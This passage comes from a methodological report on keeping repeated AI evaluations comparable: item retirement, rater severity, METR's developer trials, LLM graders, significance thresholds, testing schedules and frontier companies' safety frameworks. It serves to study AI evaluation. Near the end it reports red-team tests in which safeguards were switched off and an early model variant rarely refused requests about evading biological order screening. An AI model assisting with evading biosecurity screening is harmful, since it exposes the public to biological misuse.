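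It should also decide the rules for retirement before it sees the results. Otherwise staff may be tempted to keep a test because its trend looks impressive, or drop one because a score is awkward. Suitable rules would be:

- **Remove an item** if it is faulty, or if new models do much better on it than on similar secret items and the logs suggest that they know the answer already. A difference in scores alone isn't enough, as the case of Opus 4.6 shows.
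- **Stop using the test to rank the best models** when the confidence interval for the top score includes the highest score a perfect model could get. Faulty items may put that maximum below 100%.
- **Overlap the old and new tests** for at least one round, with at least three bridge models from different companies. These should score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests.
- **Keep the old estimates public** next to the revised ones. METR does this, which is why readers can see that GPT-4's horizon changed and by how much.
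- **Publish the retired items** only when the team no longer needs them as anchors or for bridge runs. Outsiders can then check them for faults, but later models may train on them.

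## Keeping human raters and participants comparable

Many AI tests depend on people. Raters judge a system's output, and participants work with or without the system while researchers measure their performance. If either group changes between rounds, the scores can change even if the AI doesn't, so a programme can report a false trend even when it keeps its questions and protocol fixed.

The software team might ask engineers to mark each repair out of 10 for how easy the code is to read. If a strict engineer replaces a generous one, the average may fall from 7 to 6, and readers will think that models have started writing messier code. Rater severity is how much lower or higher one rater scores than another when both judge the same work. Collecting more marks from the strict engineer doesn't help, because the same severity affects all of them.

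Changes in who participates cause a similar problem. If the team measures how much time engineers save by using AI, and the keenest users stop volunteering, AI will appear to have become less useful.

### The OECD's two panels

In 2016 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy and numeracy. It repeated the exercise in 2021 with six of the original experts and five new ones. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares the two rounds.

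The experts judged whether a research team with $1 million and one year could adapt current techniques to the test, without testing real systems themselves. In 2016 they rated each question Yes, Maybe or No. In 2021 they used a five-point scale, which the OECD converted back to the three original answers. It counted a question as solvable if more experts said Yes than No. The 2016 study had averaged the ratings, but the OECD had kept each expert's answers and could recalculate the results with the new rule.

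The table shows how the share of questions that AI could answer, according to the experts, changed between the rounds.

| Questions | Full panels | The six who served twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All literacy questions | +25 points | +37 points |
| All numeracy questions | −14 points | Rose at every level of difficulty |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | −19 points | +39 points |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above (hardest) | −35 points | +40 points |

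In literacy, both comparisons show a large rise, from 55% to 80% for the full panels and from 48% to 85% for the six. The full panels' rise was smaller partly because the five experts who left after 2016 had given middling to high ratings, which raised the starting point.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. For the experts' average literacy ratings, the OECD gives a p-value of 0.08 for the full panels and 0.05 for the six. Both values match one-sided tests, which count only a rise as evidence of change. Two-sided tests would give about 0.15 and 0.10. The rise is still plausible, since large pre-trained language models arrived between the two rounds.

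In numeracy, the full panels' result fell to 66%, which would mean that AI had become worse at maths in five years. The OECD called this implausible, and several things besides the technology had changed.

One change was in the expert group's membership. The first 11 experts disagreed so sharply about numeracy that the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning in September 2022. Nine of the 15 experts behind the second result were new, including four of the five who rated AI lowest.

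The instructions also affected the ratings. The OECD told experts in the second round to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, which includes tables, maps, graphs and pictures. Some experts still treated each question as a separate problem for a narrow system. Others, who imagined a system that could reason about all kinds of mathematical questions, gave lower ratings.

One question showed a salesperson's mileage log and asked for the travel expenses due for the last trip. Some experts thought a model could learn to read such tables if it had enough training examples. Others accepted this but doubted the same system could answer the rest of the test, so they gave the question a low rating.

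The fifth of the low raters was Vasile Rus, who had served in both rounds. His average numeracy rating fell from 70% to 2%. He explained that he had assumed a more general system in 2021, so the fall did not mean he thought AI had become worse. The six experts' average rating rose from 58% to 67%, but without Rus it would have risen from 56% to 80%. Using the same raters in both rounds prevents a change in the mix of optimists and pessimists from affecting the comparison, but it doesn't help if a rater interprets the question differently the second time.

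Clearer instructions are a better response to disagreement than dropping an outlying rater after seeing the results, which lets the team choose the trend it reports. The OECD tried to make its instructions clearer for the four specialists by giving them a fuller description of the test and nine sample questions, and by asking them to describe a system that could answer all the questions. They still disagreed. One gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones, and the other two were in between.

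The specialists agreed about what the test required. But research was moving so quickly that it mattered whether they rated current AI or AI as it might be after the year allowed for preparation. The OECD concluded that future instructions should allow less preparation time.

Staneva describes another approach the OECD tried in 2022, a single survey of a larger group of computer scientists about school science questions. The average rating from a larger group depends less on who is in it. The six experts' average numeracy ratings had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 36 points. If that spread is typical, the difference between the averages of two separate panels of 11 would have a standard error of about 15 points, even if AI had not changed. With panels of 100, the standard error would be about 5 points.

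The ratings therefore can't show whether AI improved at numeracy between 2016 and 2021. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the last experts finished rating two months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The panel expected AI to answer every question in both tests by 2026. A programme starting today would give the questions to the models directly, but it would still need raters for any task without an answer key.

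### How a strict reviewer hid an improvement

A job interview is one such task. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They used a checklist covering nine areas, such as pauses before replies, sound quality and the structure of the conversation.

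Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

score = state of the system + rater severity + noise

The state is how well the system was working when it conducted that batch of interviews. A strict reviewer's severity is a negative number. Noise covers everything else, such as an unusually difficult interview.

If two reviewers score interviews from the same batch, the state is the same for both. Subtracting one reviewer's average from the other's removes it and leaves the difference in their severity, plus some noise. If one reviewer scores two batches, subtracting removes her severity and leaves the change in the system. Here is an invented example in which each reviewer scores half of the June batch:

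| Batch | Reviewer A's average | Reviewer B's average | Average of all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 70 | | 70 |
| June | 76 | 64 | 70 |

A's scores show that the system improved by 6 points, but the overall average stayed the same because B scored the June batch 12 points lower than A did. If A had left before B arrived, the average would have fallen from 70 to 64, and nobody could have told whether B was stricter than A or the system had become worse.

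If reviewer A overlaps with reviewer B, and B later overlaps with reviewer C, the team can compare A's scores with C's through B, even if A and C never overlap. Each step adds some error, as it does when a programme links several versions of a test.

At micro1, reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The reviewer predicted an interview's score far better than its timing did. The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

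Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations, or by 0.48 after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers. Reviewer B scored 43% of the 10 August batch, and 43% of 0.79 is 0.34, which accounts for almost all of the 0.35 difference. Over the whole period, the system improved by 0.53 standard deviations, but the trend in the raw scores was nearly flat.

Reviewer A's scores need no adjustment, so they provide a check on the adjusted figure. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the adjusted 0.102.

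A single correction for each reviewer would not have been enough, because the gap between A and B depended on what they were judging. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on pauses but only 0.13 below on conversation structure. They agreed closely on whether the video had frozen, which is easier to judge than whether a pause was too long. B was more lenient about the worst problems, flagging critical failures less often than A did. A programme should therefore estimate each reviewer's severity separately for each part of its grading guide.

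The correction works only if the team assigns interviews to reviewers without regard to difficulty. A and B scored different interviews from the same batch, so B would have looked strict if he had received the harder ones. Having both reviewers score some of the same interviews avoids this problem.

Each reviewer's severity also has to stay roughly constant. The gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, which is more than chance would explain, but it showed no steady trend. The adjustment is therefore good enough for detecting a change over several months, but not for measuring the system's performance precisely in one batch. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, this would have looked like an improvement in the system.

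The study covers one company and one system, and nearly all its evidence about severity comes from two people. The people being interviewed also changed, with referrals supplying 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito could not rule out that this shift affected the scores, although support requests about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems.

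They also do not claim that the evaluations caused the improvement. Reviewers scored interviews throughout, so no comparable system went without evaluation.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

Reviewers at micro1 scored whatever interviews they received. In METR's trials of AI coding tools, participants could choose which work to submit, and their choices changed as the tools improved.

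METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when they could.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether this had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the trial's results were unreliable. The table compares the two trials, using figures for the second from METR (2026).

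| | First trial | Second trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Effect of AI on time taken | 19% longer (interval: 2% to 39% longer) | Returning developers: 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer). New developers: 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

Tasks varied in length, so a simple average of the times could be misleading. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, METR appears to have adjusted for each developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI. Developers made these estimates before they knew whether they could use AI.

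Tasks took 19% longer with AI across all 16 developers in METR's first trial, while the 18% reduction in the second trial covers only the ten who returned. To compare the results fairly, METR would need to recalculate the first one for those ten developers. The second trial's confidence intervals also include no effect from AI.

A bigger problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. One said that working "the old fashioned way" was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

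Random assignment can't correct for this, because METR could assign only the tasks that developers submitted. An invented example shows how much the result could be off. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI:

- **First round:** AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on the other two. The developer holds back those two, so the trial measures a saving of 10%. The real saving is 24%.
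- **Second round:** AI saves 15% on five tasks and 85% on the other five. The developer holds back those five, so the trial measures 15%. The real saving is 50%.

The real saving has more than doubled, but the measured saving has risen by only 5 points, so the trial leaves more of AI's benefit unmeasured as AI improves.

Some developers were already holding back tasks in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Both trials therefore probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most, and the problem seems to have been worse in the second. The same developer thought people would be wrong to cite the first trial's result three months later, and hoped METR would publish a follow-up.

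The lower pay probably also made developers more selective. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason, but it can't separate the two effects because it changed the pay at the same time.

Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. For some developers, the quality of the code or the amount of testing and documentation also differed between tasks done with and without AI.

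METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the second trial probably understates the benefit. But it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

METR considered running shorter trials with higher pay, so that fewer people would refuse to take part. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would make it pointless to hold back particular tasks. But people might be even less willing to join if they risked having no AI at all, and such a trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. METR also considered giving everyone the same task, which would stop developers from choosing work that suited them.

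METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on a fixed task and could use AI. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave each participant eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training program. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

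Nobody in this trial had to give up AI, so developers had less reason to refuse to take part. But the trial compared a newer model with an older one, so it can't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. One task is also weak evidence about research in general. To build a series, METR could compare each new model with the previous one and multiply the speed-ups, but errors would build up, and each older model would have to remain available for the next comparison.

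### Language models as graders

Using a language model to grade answers avoids rater fatigue and turnover, but Zhang and Esposito note that such graders also differ in severity and that their behaviour changes between versions. They recommend treating each version of a grader as a separate rater. A programme that switches to AI graders can therefore still lose comparability when the grader's version or prompt changes.

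The problem is easier to fix with AI graders, because a team that has saved its old outputs can cheaply grade them again. Suppose last year's model scored 62% with the old grader, and this year's model scores 66% with a new one. If last year's answers score only 58% with the new grader, the improvement is 8 points, not 4.

The team could instead run an open-weight grader on its own machines and never change it. This keeps the grader available, but as models improve, it may fail to recognise correct solutions that are more advanced than anything it could produce.

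A consistent grader can also be unfairly harsh on one of the systems it compares, as the automatic judge was when it marked down the June version of GPT-4 for its formatting. Subtracting a fixed severity can't correct this error, because the grader's severity differs between models.

Human experts should score a sample of answers from every model in each round. If the automated grader usually scores answers 3 points lower than the experts do, but scores the newest model's answers 10 points lower, the team should read those answers before it reports a trend. Some of the experts also need to stay on the panel from one round to the next, or a change in the panel could look like a fault in the grader.

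### A procedure for each round

1. **Fix the instructions.** Write down exactly what raters should judge, with an example for each mark. If they have to imagine a system, state how general it is and which date they should assume, and ask them to describe it before they start. If the instructions must change, have the same raters use both versions on separate random halves of one sample.

2. **Overlap the raters.** Keep at least one rater from the previous round and assign work at random. Have two raters score part of every batch. With the amount of noise that Zhang and Esposito found, two reviewers who each scored 100 different interviews from one batch would give an estimate of their severity gap with a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations. Scoring the same interviews should make it more precise.

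3. **Score old samples again.** Remove the dates and model names from some answers from earlier rounds, and mix them with the new ones. If a rater now gives lower marks to the old answers, her standards have changed. This can reveal a shift that all the raters share, which overlap alone can't do. Use answers that she is unlikely to remember.

4. **Adjust before reporting a trend.** Estimate severity for each part of the grading guide, and publish the raw scores next to the adjusted ones. Keep every individual rating, so that later teams can recalculate old results under a new rule.

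5. **Keep recruitment the same.** Use the same pay and the same conditions for joining. If either has to change, offer some participants the old terms for one more round to measure the effect.

6. **Record refusals.** Count the people who declined and ask them why. Before assigning any tasks, ask participants to list all their planned work, including what they won't submit, and estimate how long each task would take without AI. Record which assigned tasks they abandon and whether they could use AI on them.

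The team can use the record of refusals to work out how wrong its result could be. If participants submit 70% of their work, and AI saves 4% of the time on that work but would save between 4% and 80% on the rest, the total saving is between 4% and 27%. The team should publish this range in every round, because a widening range is a sign that the trial is becoming less representative of how people work.

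## Choosing how often to test, and telling change from noise

Suppose the software team now tests models on 500 faults. Last year's best model repaired 400 of them and this year's best repairs 416, a rise of 3.2 percentage points. Even with the same protocol and scoring, a rise that small could be luck. The team needs to know how large a gap luck can produce before it chooses a schedule, because if rounds are too close together, the differences between them will mostly be due to chance.

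### How large a gap chance can produce

If a model scores *p* on *n* items, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose first that the team draws 500 new faults of the same average difficulty each year:

1. At 80%, the standard error of one round is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.
2. Both rounds vary by chance, so the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √2 = 2.5 points.
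3. The usual 95% test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, which is about 5 points.

The 3.2-point rise would fail this test.

If the team used the same 500 faults both years, it can compare the results fault by fault using McNemar's test. Suppose 50 answers changed, 33 from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The standard error of the net change is then √50 = 7.1 faults, or 1.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 2.8 points, which the same 3.2-point rise exceeds.

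| Items | Gap needed with new items each round | Gap needed with the same items, if a tenth of answers change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |

Halving the gap needed to tell change from noise takes four times as many items. Reusing items takes much less work, but gives them more time to leak. Reuse also helps less when the models are very different. Two models that each score 80% but whose failures are unrelated would disagree on 32% of the items, and the gap needed would return to 5 points.

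These thresholds are the smallest gaps worth reporting, but the team can reliably detect only larger changes. If the true improvement were exactly 2.8 points, the measured one would fall below the threshold about half the time. The team has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 4 points with the same faults, or about 7 with new ones. If models gain half a point a month on this test, improvements of that size take eight months with the same faults and 14 with new ones.

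When the team retests a single system to look for drift, many of the changed answers may come from randomness in its output. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of this randomness. If it accounts for all the changes, five attempts per fault in each round would cut the threshold from 2.8 points to 1.2.

False alarms are also likely in a programme with many tests. If it runs 20 tests and nothing has changed, on average one will still show a statistically significant change at the 95% confidence level.

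### What 92 pairs can show

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals on a five-point scale. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

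Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 10 points, so its true accuracy could be from 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues describe it as narrowly above chance and the other 18 as within the noise. If all 19 had been guessing independently, there would still have been a 38% chance that at least one scored above the noise.

More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. The second result makes luck a less likely explanation, but both results come from the same benchmark.

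The comparison with humans is stronger. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time on the 85 pairs that Baig and colleagues could check. That is 17 points above Fable 5's rate, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points.

All these margins are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 92 pairs as independent. The pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. A model that badly misjudged a proposal that appears in ten pairs could lose 11 points.

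Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The rerun is weak evidence that AI is getting worse at judging research.

The fall from 60% to about 50% is a comparison between different models, so it doesn't show that any one model declined. It is also small for a test of 92 pairs, where two independent scores in this range would have to differ by about 14 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Comparing the models pair by pair could lower that threshold, but a 10-point gap would be significant only if their results differed on no more than 22 pairs. A test with a good chance of detecting a 10-point fall would need about 380 independent pairs.

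A score far enough below chance could be more informative. A model that guesses will often score 45%, but it will rarely get 36 or fewer of the 92 right (39%). A model that did so would probably consistently prefer proposals that the experts disliked, so reversing its choices would give above-chance accuracy.

Baig and colleagues found one bias that could have this effect. They told people not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models given the same instructions still did. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points. But there were only 18 such pairs, so the models got only about three more right.

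Fable 5's score differs by 12 points between effort settings, which is more than the fall the rerun is supposed to show. A fair comparison therefore needs the same effort setting, prompts and instructions, and ideally a new run of Fable 5 alongside the newer models. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the models nor the researchers had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. With more time, they might have preferred different proposals, which would change every model's score.

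### A few runs can show a large change

Small tests work well when the change is big enough. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers left no deliberate way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is clear without a significance test. But all the runs used one network, so they are better evidence about Zero Energy than about company networks in general.

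Rates of progress are harder to measure with few tasks. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model directed the same coding agent, so differences in coding ability did not affect the comparison. A model that matched the best human expert's score with half the computing power would get a multiplier of 2.

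Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn estimates that the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, the interval for Opus 5.5 covers almost six months of progress. Monthly rounds with eight tasks would therefore give little evidence of whether progress had sped up that month.

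The choice of measure matters even more. Sherburn found no sign of faster progress when comparing the models' final scores instead of their multipliers, and the doubling time was 14.6 months. More frequent testing wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both results come from the same tests. A programme should choose its main measure before the first round, and also publish the other measure if the two disagree.

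### How long a result stays useful

A precise result can still go out of date. Zhang and Esposito, who showed how a strict reviewer hid a job-interview agent's improvement, also asked how long a round of scores stays useful.

In their model, the agent's reliability moves up or down by an unpredictable amount each week, and *q* is the variance of that weekly movement. Variances add up, so if the firm's uncertainty has a variance of *P* just after a round, it is *P* + *qs* after *s* weeks. The firm then has to balance two costs:

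- **Testing:** a round costs *c*, so testing every *h* weeks costs *c*/*h* per week.
- **Uncertainty:** the variance from drift grows from zero to *qh* between rounds and averages *qh*/2. If each unit of variance costs *k* per week in bad decisions, this costs *kqh*/2 per week.

A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

*h* = √(2*c* / (*kq*)).

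Suppose a round costs $4,000, *k* is $2,000, and *q* is 0.04. The best interval is √(8,000 / 80), or 10 weeks. If the drift variance is four times as large, the best interval falls to 5 weeks. The table shows what happens with the original drift variance if the firm picks a different interval.

| Interval | Testing, per week | Uncertainty, per week | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 weeks | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
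| 10 weeks | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| 20 weeks | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |

Getting the interval wrong by a factor of two raises the total by only a quarter, so rough estimates of *c*, *k* and *q* are good enough.

The formula assumes that a round's sampling error is small compared with the drift between rounds. If rounds are noisy, the best interval is shorter, because the firm can combine the results of several rounds.

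*k* is the hardest number to estimate. Zhang and Esposito did not know it, or the full cost of a round, so they did not calculate a best interval. But a firm can check its current schedule by using the formula to find the *k* at which that schedule would be best. The interview company paid its raters $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 for each fortnightly round. With the drift that Zhang and Esposito measured, a fortnight would be the best interval if *k* were about $240,000. At that value, a typical error of 0.2 standard deviations in judging the agent's reliability would cost the company nearly $10,000 a week. A manager may find that weekly cost easier to judge than *k*, especially for an agent that conducts tens of thousands of interviews a week.

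### The five-week horizon

Zhang and Esposito did estimate how long it would take for uncertainty to reach the size of a change the firm cares about. They used 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around an update to the agent. The standard deviation of a week's unexplained movement was 0.086, so *q* is 0.0074. Uncertainty just after the last round had a variance of about 0.003, and the horizon is

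(0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 = 5 weeks.

After five weeks without a test or an update, the company could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around the earlier update. Uncertainty about the rate of critical failures, such as sound and video drifting badly out of sync, reached 2.9 percentage points after 12 weeks. That rate had a range of only about 4 points over the whole study, so 12 weeks without testing would leave the company with little idea of the current rate.

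The five-week estimate is very imprecise. With only 14 rounds of data, the 95% interval for the drift rate gives a horizon of 1 to 21 weeks. The agent also did not drift at the steady rate the model assumes. Most of the movement came in three steps: around an update in April, in late May, and around updates in late July. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for all three, they found no significant drift in the remaining weeks, although they could not rule out a fair amount.

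Other programmes can use the same method to work out their own figure once they have several rounds of results, but they shouldn't reuse this one. A system that uses a dated model version and logs every change to its settings will probably have a longer horizon than one that uses an alias.

### Calendar or triggers

The interview company could have predicted two of those three steps, because each came just after it changed the agent. If it had tested only after updates, it would have missed the largest step, in late May. Nothing in the company's records explains that step. The cause could have been an unlogged change, an unannounced change to the underlying model, or a different mix of job applicants.

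A programme therefore needs both regular dates and triggers, which are events that set off an extra round.

| Reason for a round | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A date in the calendar | Changes nobody announced | Problems that start and end between rounds |
| A new release | Differences from the previous model | Later changes under the same name |
| A jump in training compute | New abilities before release | Gains from better reasoning or scaffolds |
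| A new scaffold | Gains from an unchanged model | Scaffolds that nobody has published |
| An incident | Failures that existing tests don't cover | Any problem that hasn't yet caused visible harm |

When a release triggers testing, one test may not be enough. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that with the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading the screening of biological orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. If SecureBio had tested only the early variant, its findings on the model's own refusals would have been out of date before the release.

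Triggered rounds should also report separate scores for different kinds of failure. After the April update, the interview agent's overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but its rate of critical failures also rose by 4.7 percentage points.

Testing on a fixed schedule is better for measuring a trend than testing in response to events. If a programme tests mainly after incidents, it will tend to test systems when they are performing unusually badly, and the next round will look like a recovery even if nobody fixed anything. The programme should still publish results from tests triggered by events, but it should mark them and calculate the main trend without them.

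### What the companies have written down

The first safety frameworks from the leading AI companies tied testing to increases in "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for more efficient training methods. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, called for tests at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore have led to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of further training and similar improvements.

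Anthropic has since moved towards a regular schedule. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, plus internal models that Anthropic decides could pose significant extra risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a section on the scope and timing of these reports. The reporting deadlines don't require any particular test to be rerun, so a report could rely partly on older results.

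OpenAI relies more on triggers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach one of the framework's risk thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company has built automated tests to keep up, and experts still carry out slower "deep dives". In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit new legal requirements and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

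Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, combines regular testing with a safety margin. The company sets an alert threshold for each dangerous ability, low enough that a model below it in one round of testing should not reach the dangerous level before the next. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold.

The margin depends on the interval between tests. If an ability doubles every three months, as experimental skill recently has by one of Sherburn's measures, it can double twice in a six-month gap, so the alert would have to go off at a quarter of the dangerous level, and lower still to allow for error in the test. With tests every three months, half the dangerous level would be enough. Outsiders can't check this calculation if the commitment is only to test "regularly".

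### Testing all the time

The best argument for continuous testing is the step change in late May. No release or update would have prompted a test, and a company that tested quarterly might not have noticed the change for months.

Continuous testing can also reveal faults before they affect anyone. On a pre-release version of the interview agent, reviewers' average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 over several weeks. The problem never reached the public version, although no record shows whether the scores or the engineers' own tests led to the fix. Scores on the detailed checklist barely changed during the decline, so an automated test built from that checklist could have missed the problem however often it ran.

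One objection to daily testing is cost. At the prices given earlier, running Shi and colleagues' five agent benchmarks every day would cost between $1 million and $2.1 million a year for each model. Daily testing also sends private test items to a company's servers far more often, so the items are more likely to leak.

A daily test at the 95% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year if the system never changed. If the original score is well measured, repeating the test after each alarm and acting only when both results agree would cut this to about one a year, but delay any response by a day.

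Frequent results are also of little use to people who can't act on them. In Zhang and Esposito's model, testing has no value if the findings can't affect what the firm does next. The interview company received findings about every fortnight but updated its public agent only three times in five months. It may have combined changes deliberately, but daily scores would probably not have led to many more repairs.

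Zhang and Esposito point out that continuous testing is the best schedule only if testing costs almost nothing or the system drifts extremely fast. The checks described earlier for small changes in a model's replies cost almost nothing, so a programme can run them every hour. If a check finds a lasting change, the programme can run 100 of its usual items, then hold a full round if the score has moved by more than chance would explain. A 100-item test can miss a fall of 5 points, so the programme should keep its scheduled rounds even when the hourly checks find nothing.

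## The institution, money and access a programme needs

A testing schedule is only useful if someone can keep to it. Suppose the team that tests software repair runs its first round on a two-year grant, using a university server and free credits from an AI company. By the third round, the grant and the credits may have run out.

### What has to outlast a study

| Need | What goes wrong without it | What to get in writing |
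| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | A new director drops the series for another project | A public duty to run the tests and report at set intervals |
| Multi-year funds | A gap between grants becomes a gap in the series | Money for at least three rounds, plus a reserve for extra ones |
| Permanent staff | Nobody remembers why an item or a time limit changed | Two people who can each run a whole round |
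| Compute | The team tests fewer models or allows fewer attempts | A budget for model fees, and machines for the open-weight models used as references and graders |
| Secure storage | Items leak, or nobody can rescore old answers | Who owns the items and outputs, who can read them, and how long to keep them |
| Access to models | The newest model is missing, or an old one disappears before a bridge run | Early access to new models and enough notice of retirement for a final run |
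| Right to publish | The series leaves out the worst results | A fixed period for the company to check facts and security, with no veto |

A company can create a false trend by vetoing the publication of just one result. If four successive models score 60%, 64%, 55% and 70% on a safety test and the company blocks the third result, readers will see steady improvement.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to reach and publish their own conclusions, they must be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to continue them. A team can meet one condition without the others. For example, it might be free to publish its conclusions but lose access to the models.

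### How TREC runs a round

NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has tested search systems since 1992. Each system has to search a large collection for documents that answer a set of questions.

Lack of money had held back this kind of test for years. In 1975 the British researchers Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed building a large test collection, but never got enough funding. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, report that the largest collection in common use before TREC had about 12,000 documents. In 1991 the US defence research agency DARPA paid for Donna Harman of NIST to build one with about 750,000 documents. Harman suggested sharing it with all researchers and holding a workshop to compare their systems.

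Nobody could read 750,000 documents to find every relevant one, so TREC used pooling, a method from the 1975 proposal. The organisers combine the documents that each system ranks highest, such as its first 100, and human assessors judge only those. This saves a lot of work, but in a long series a later system may find relevant documents that no earlier system ranked highly, and the usual scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant.

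A round takes a year:

1. **November and December:** Researchers propose tracks, which are tasks with their own documents, questions and scoring. A committee from government, industry and universities chooses among them.
2. **Winter and spring:** NIST and the track leaders prepare the tests. Participants receive the documents around March and the questions in May or June.
3. **Summer:** Participants run their own systems and usually have six to eight weeks to return the results.
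4. **Late summer and autumn:** Assessors judge the pooled documents. For many tracks, NIST hires former intelligence analysts to do this.
5. **November:** Participants meet to discuss what worked and what failed, and to propose tracks for the following year.

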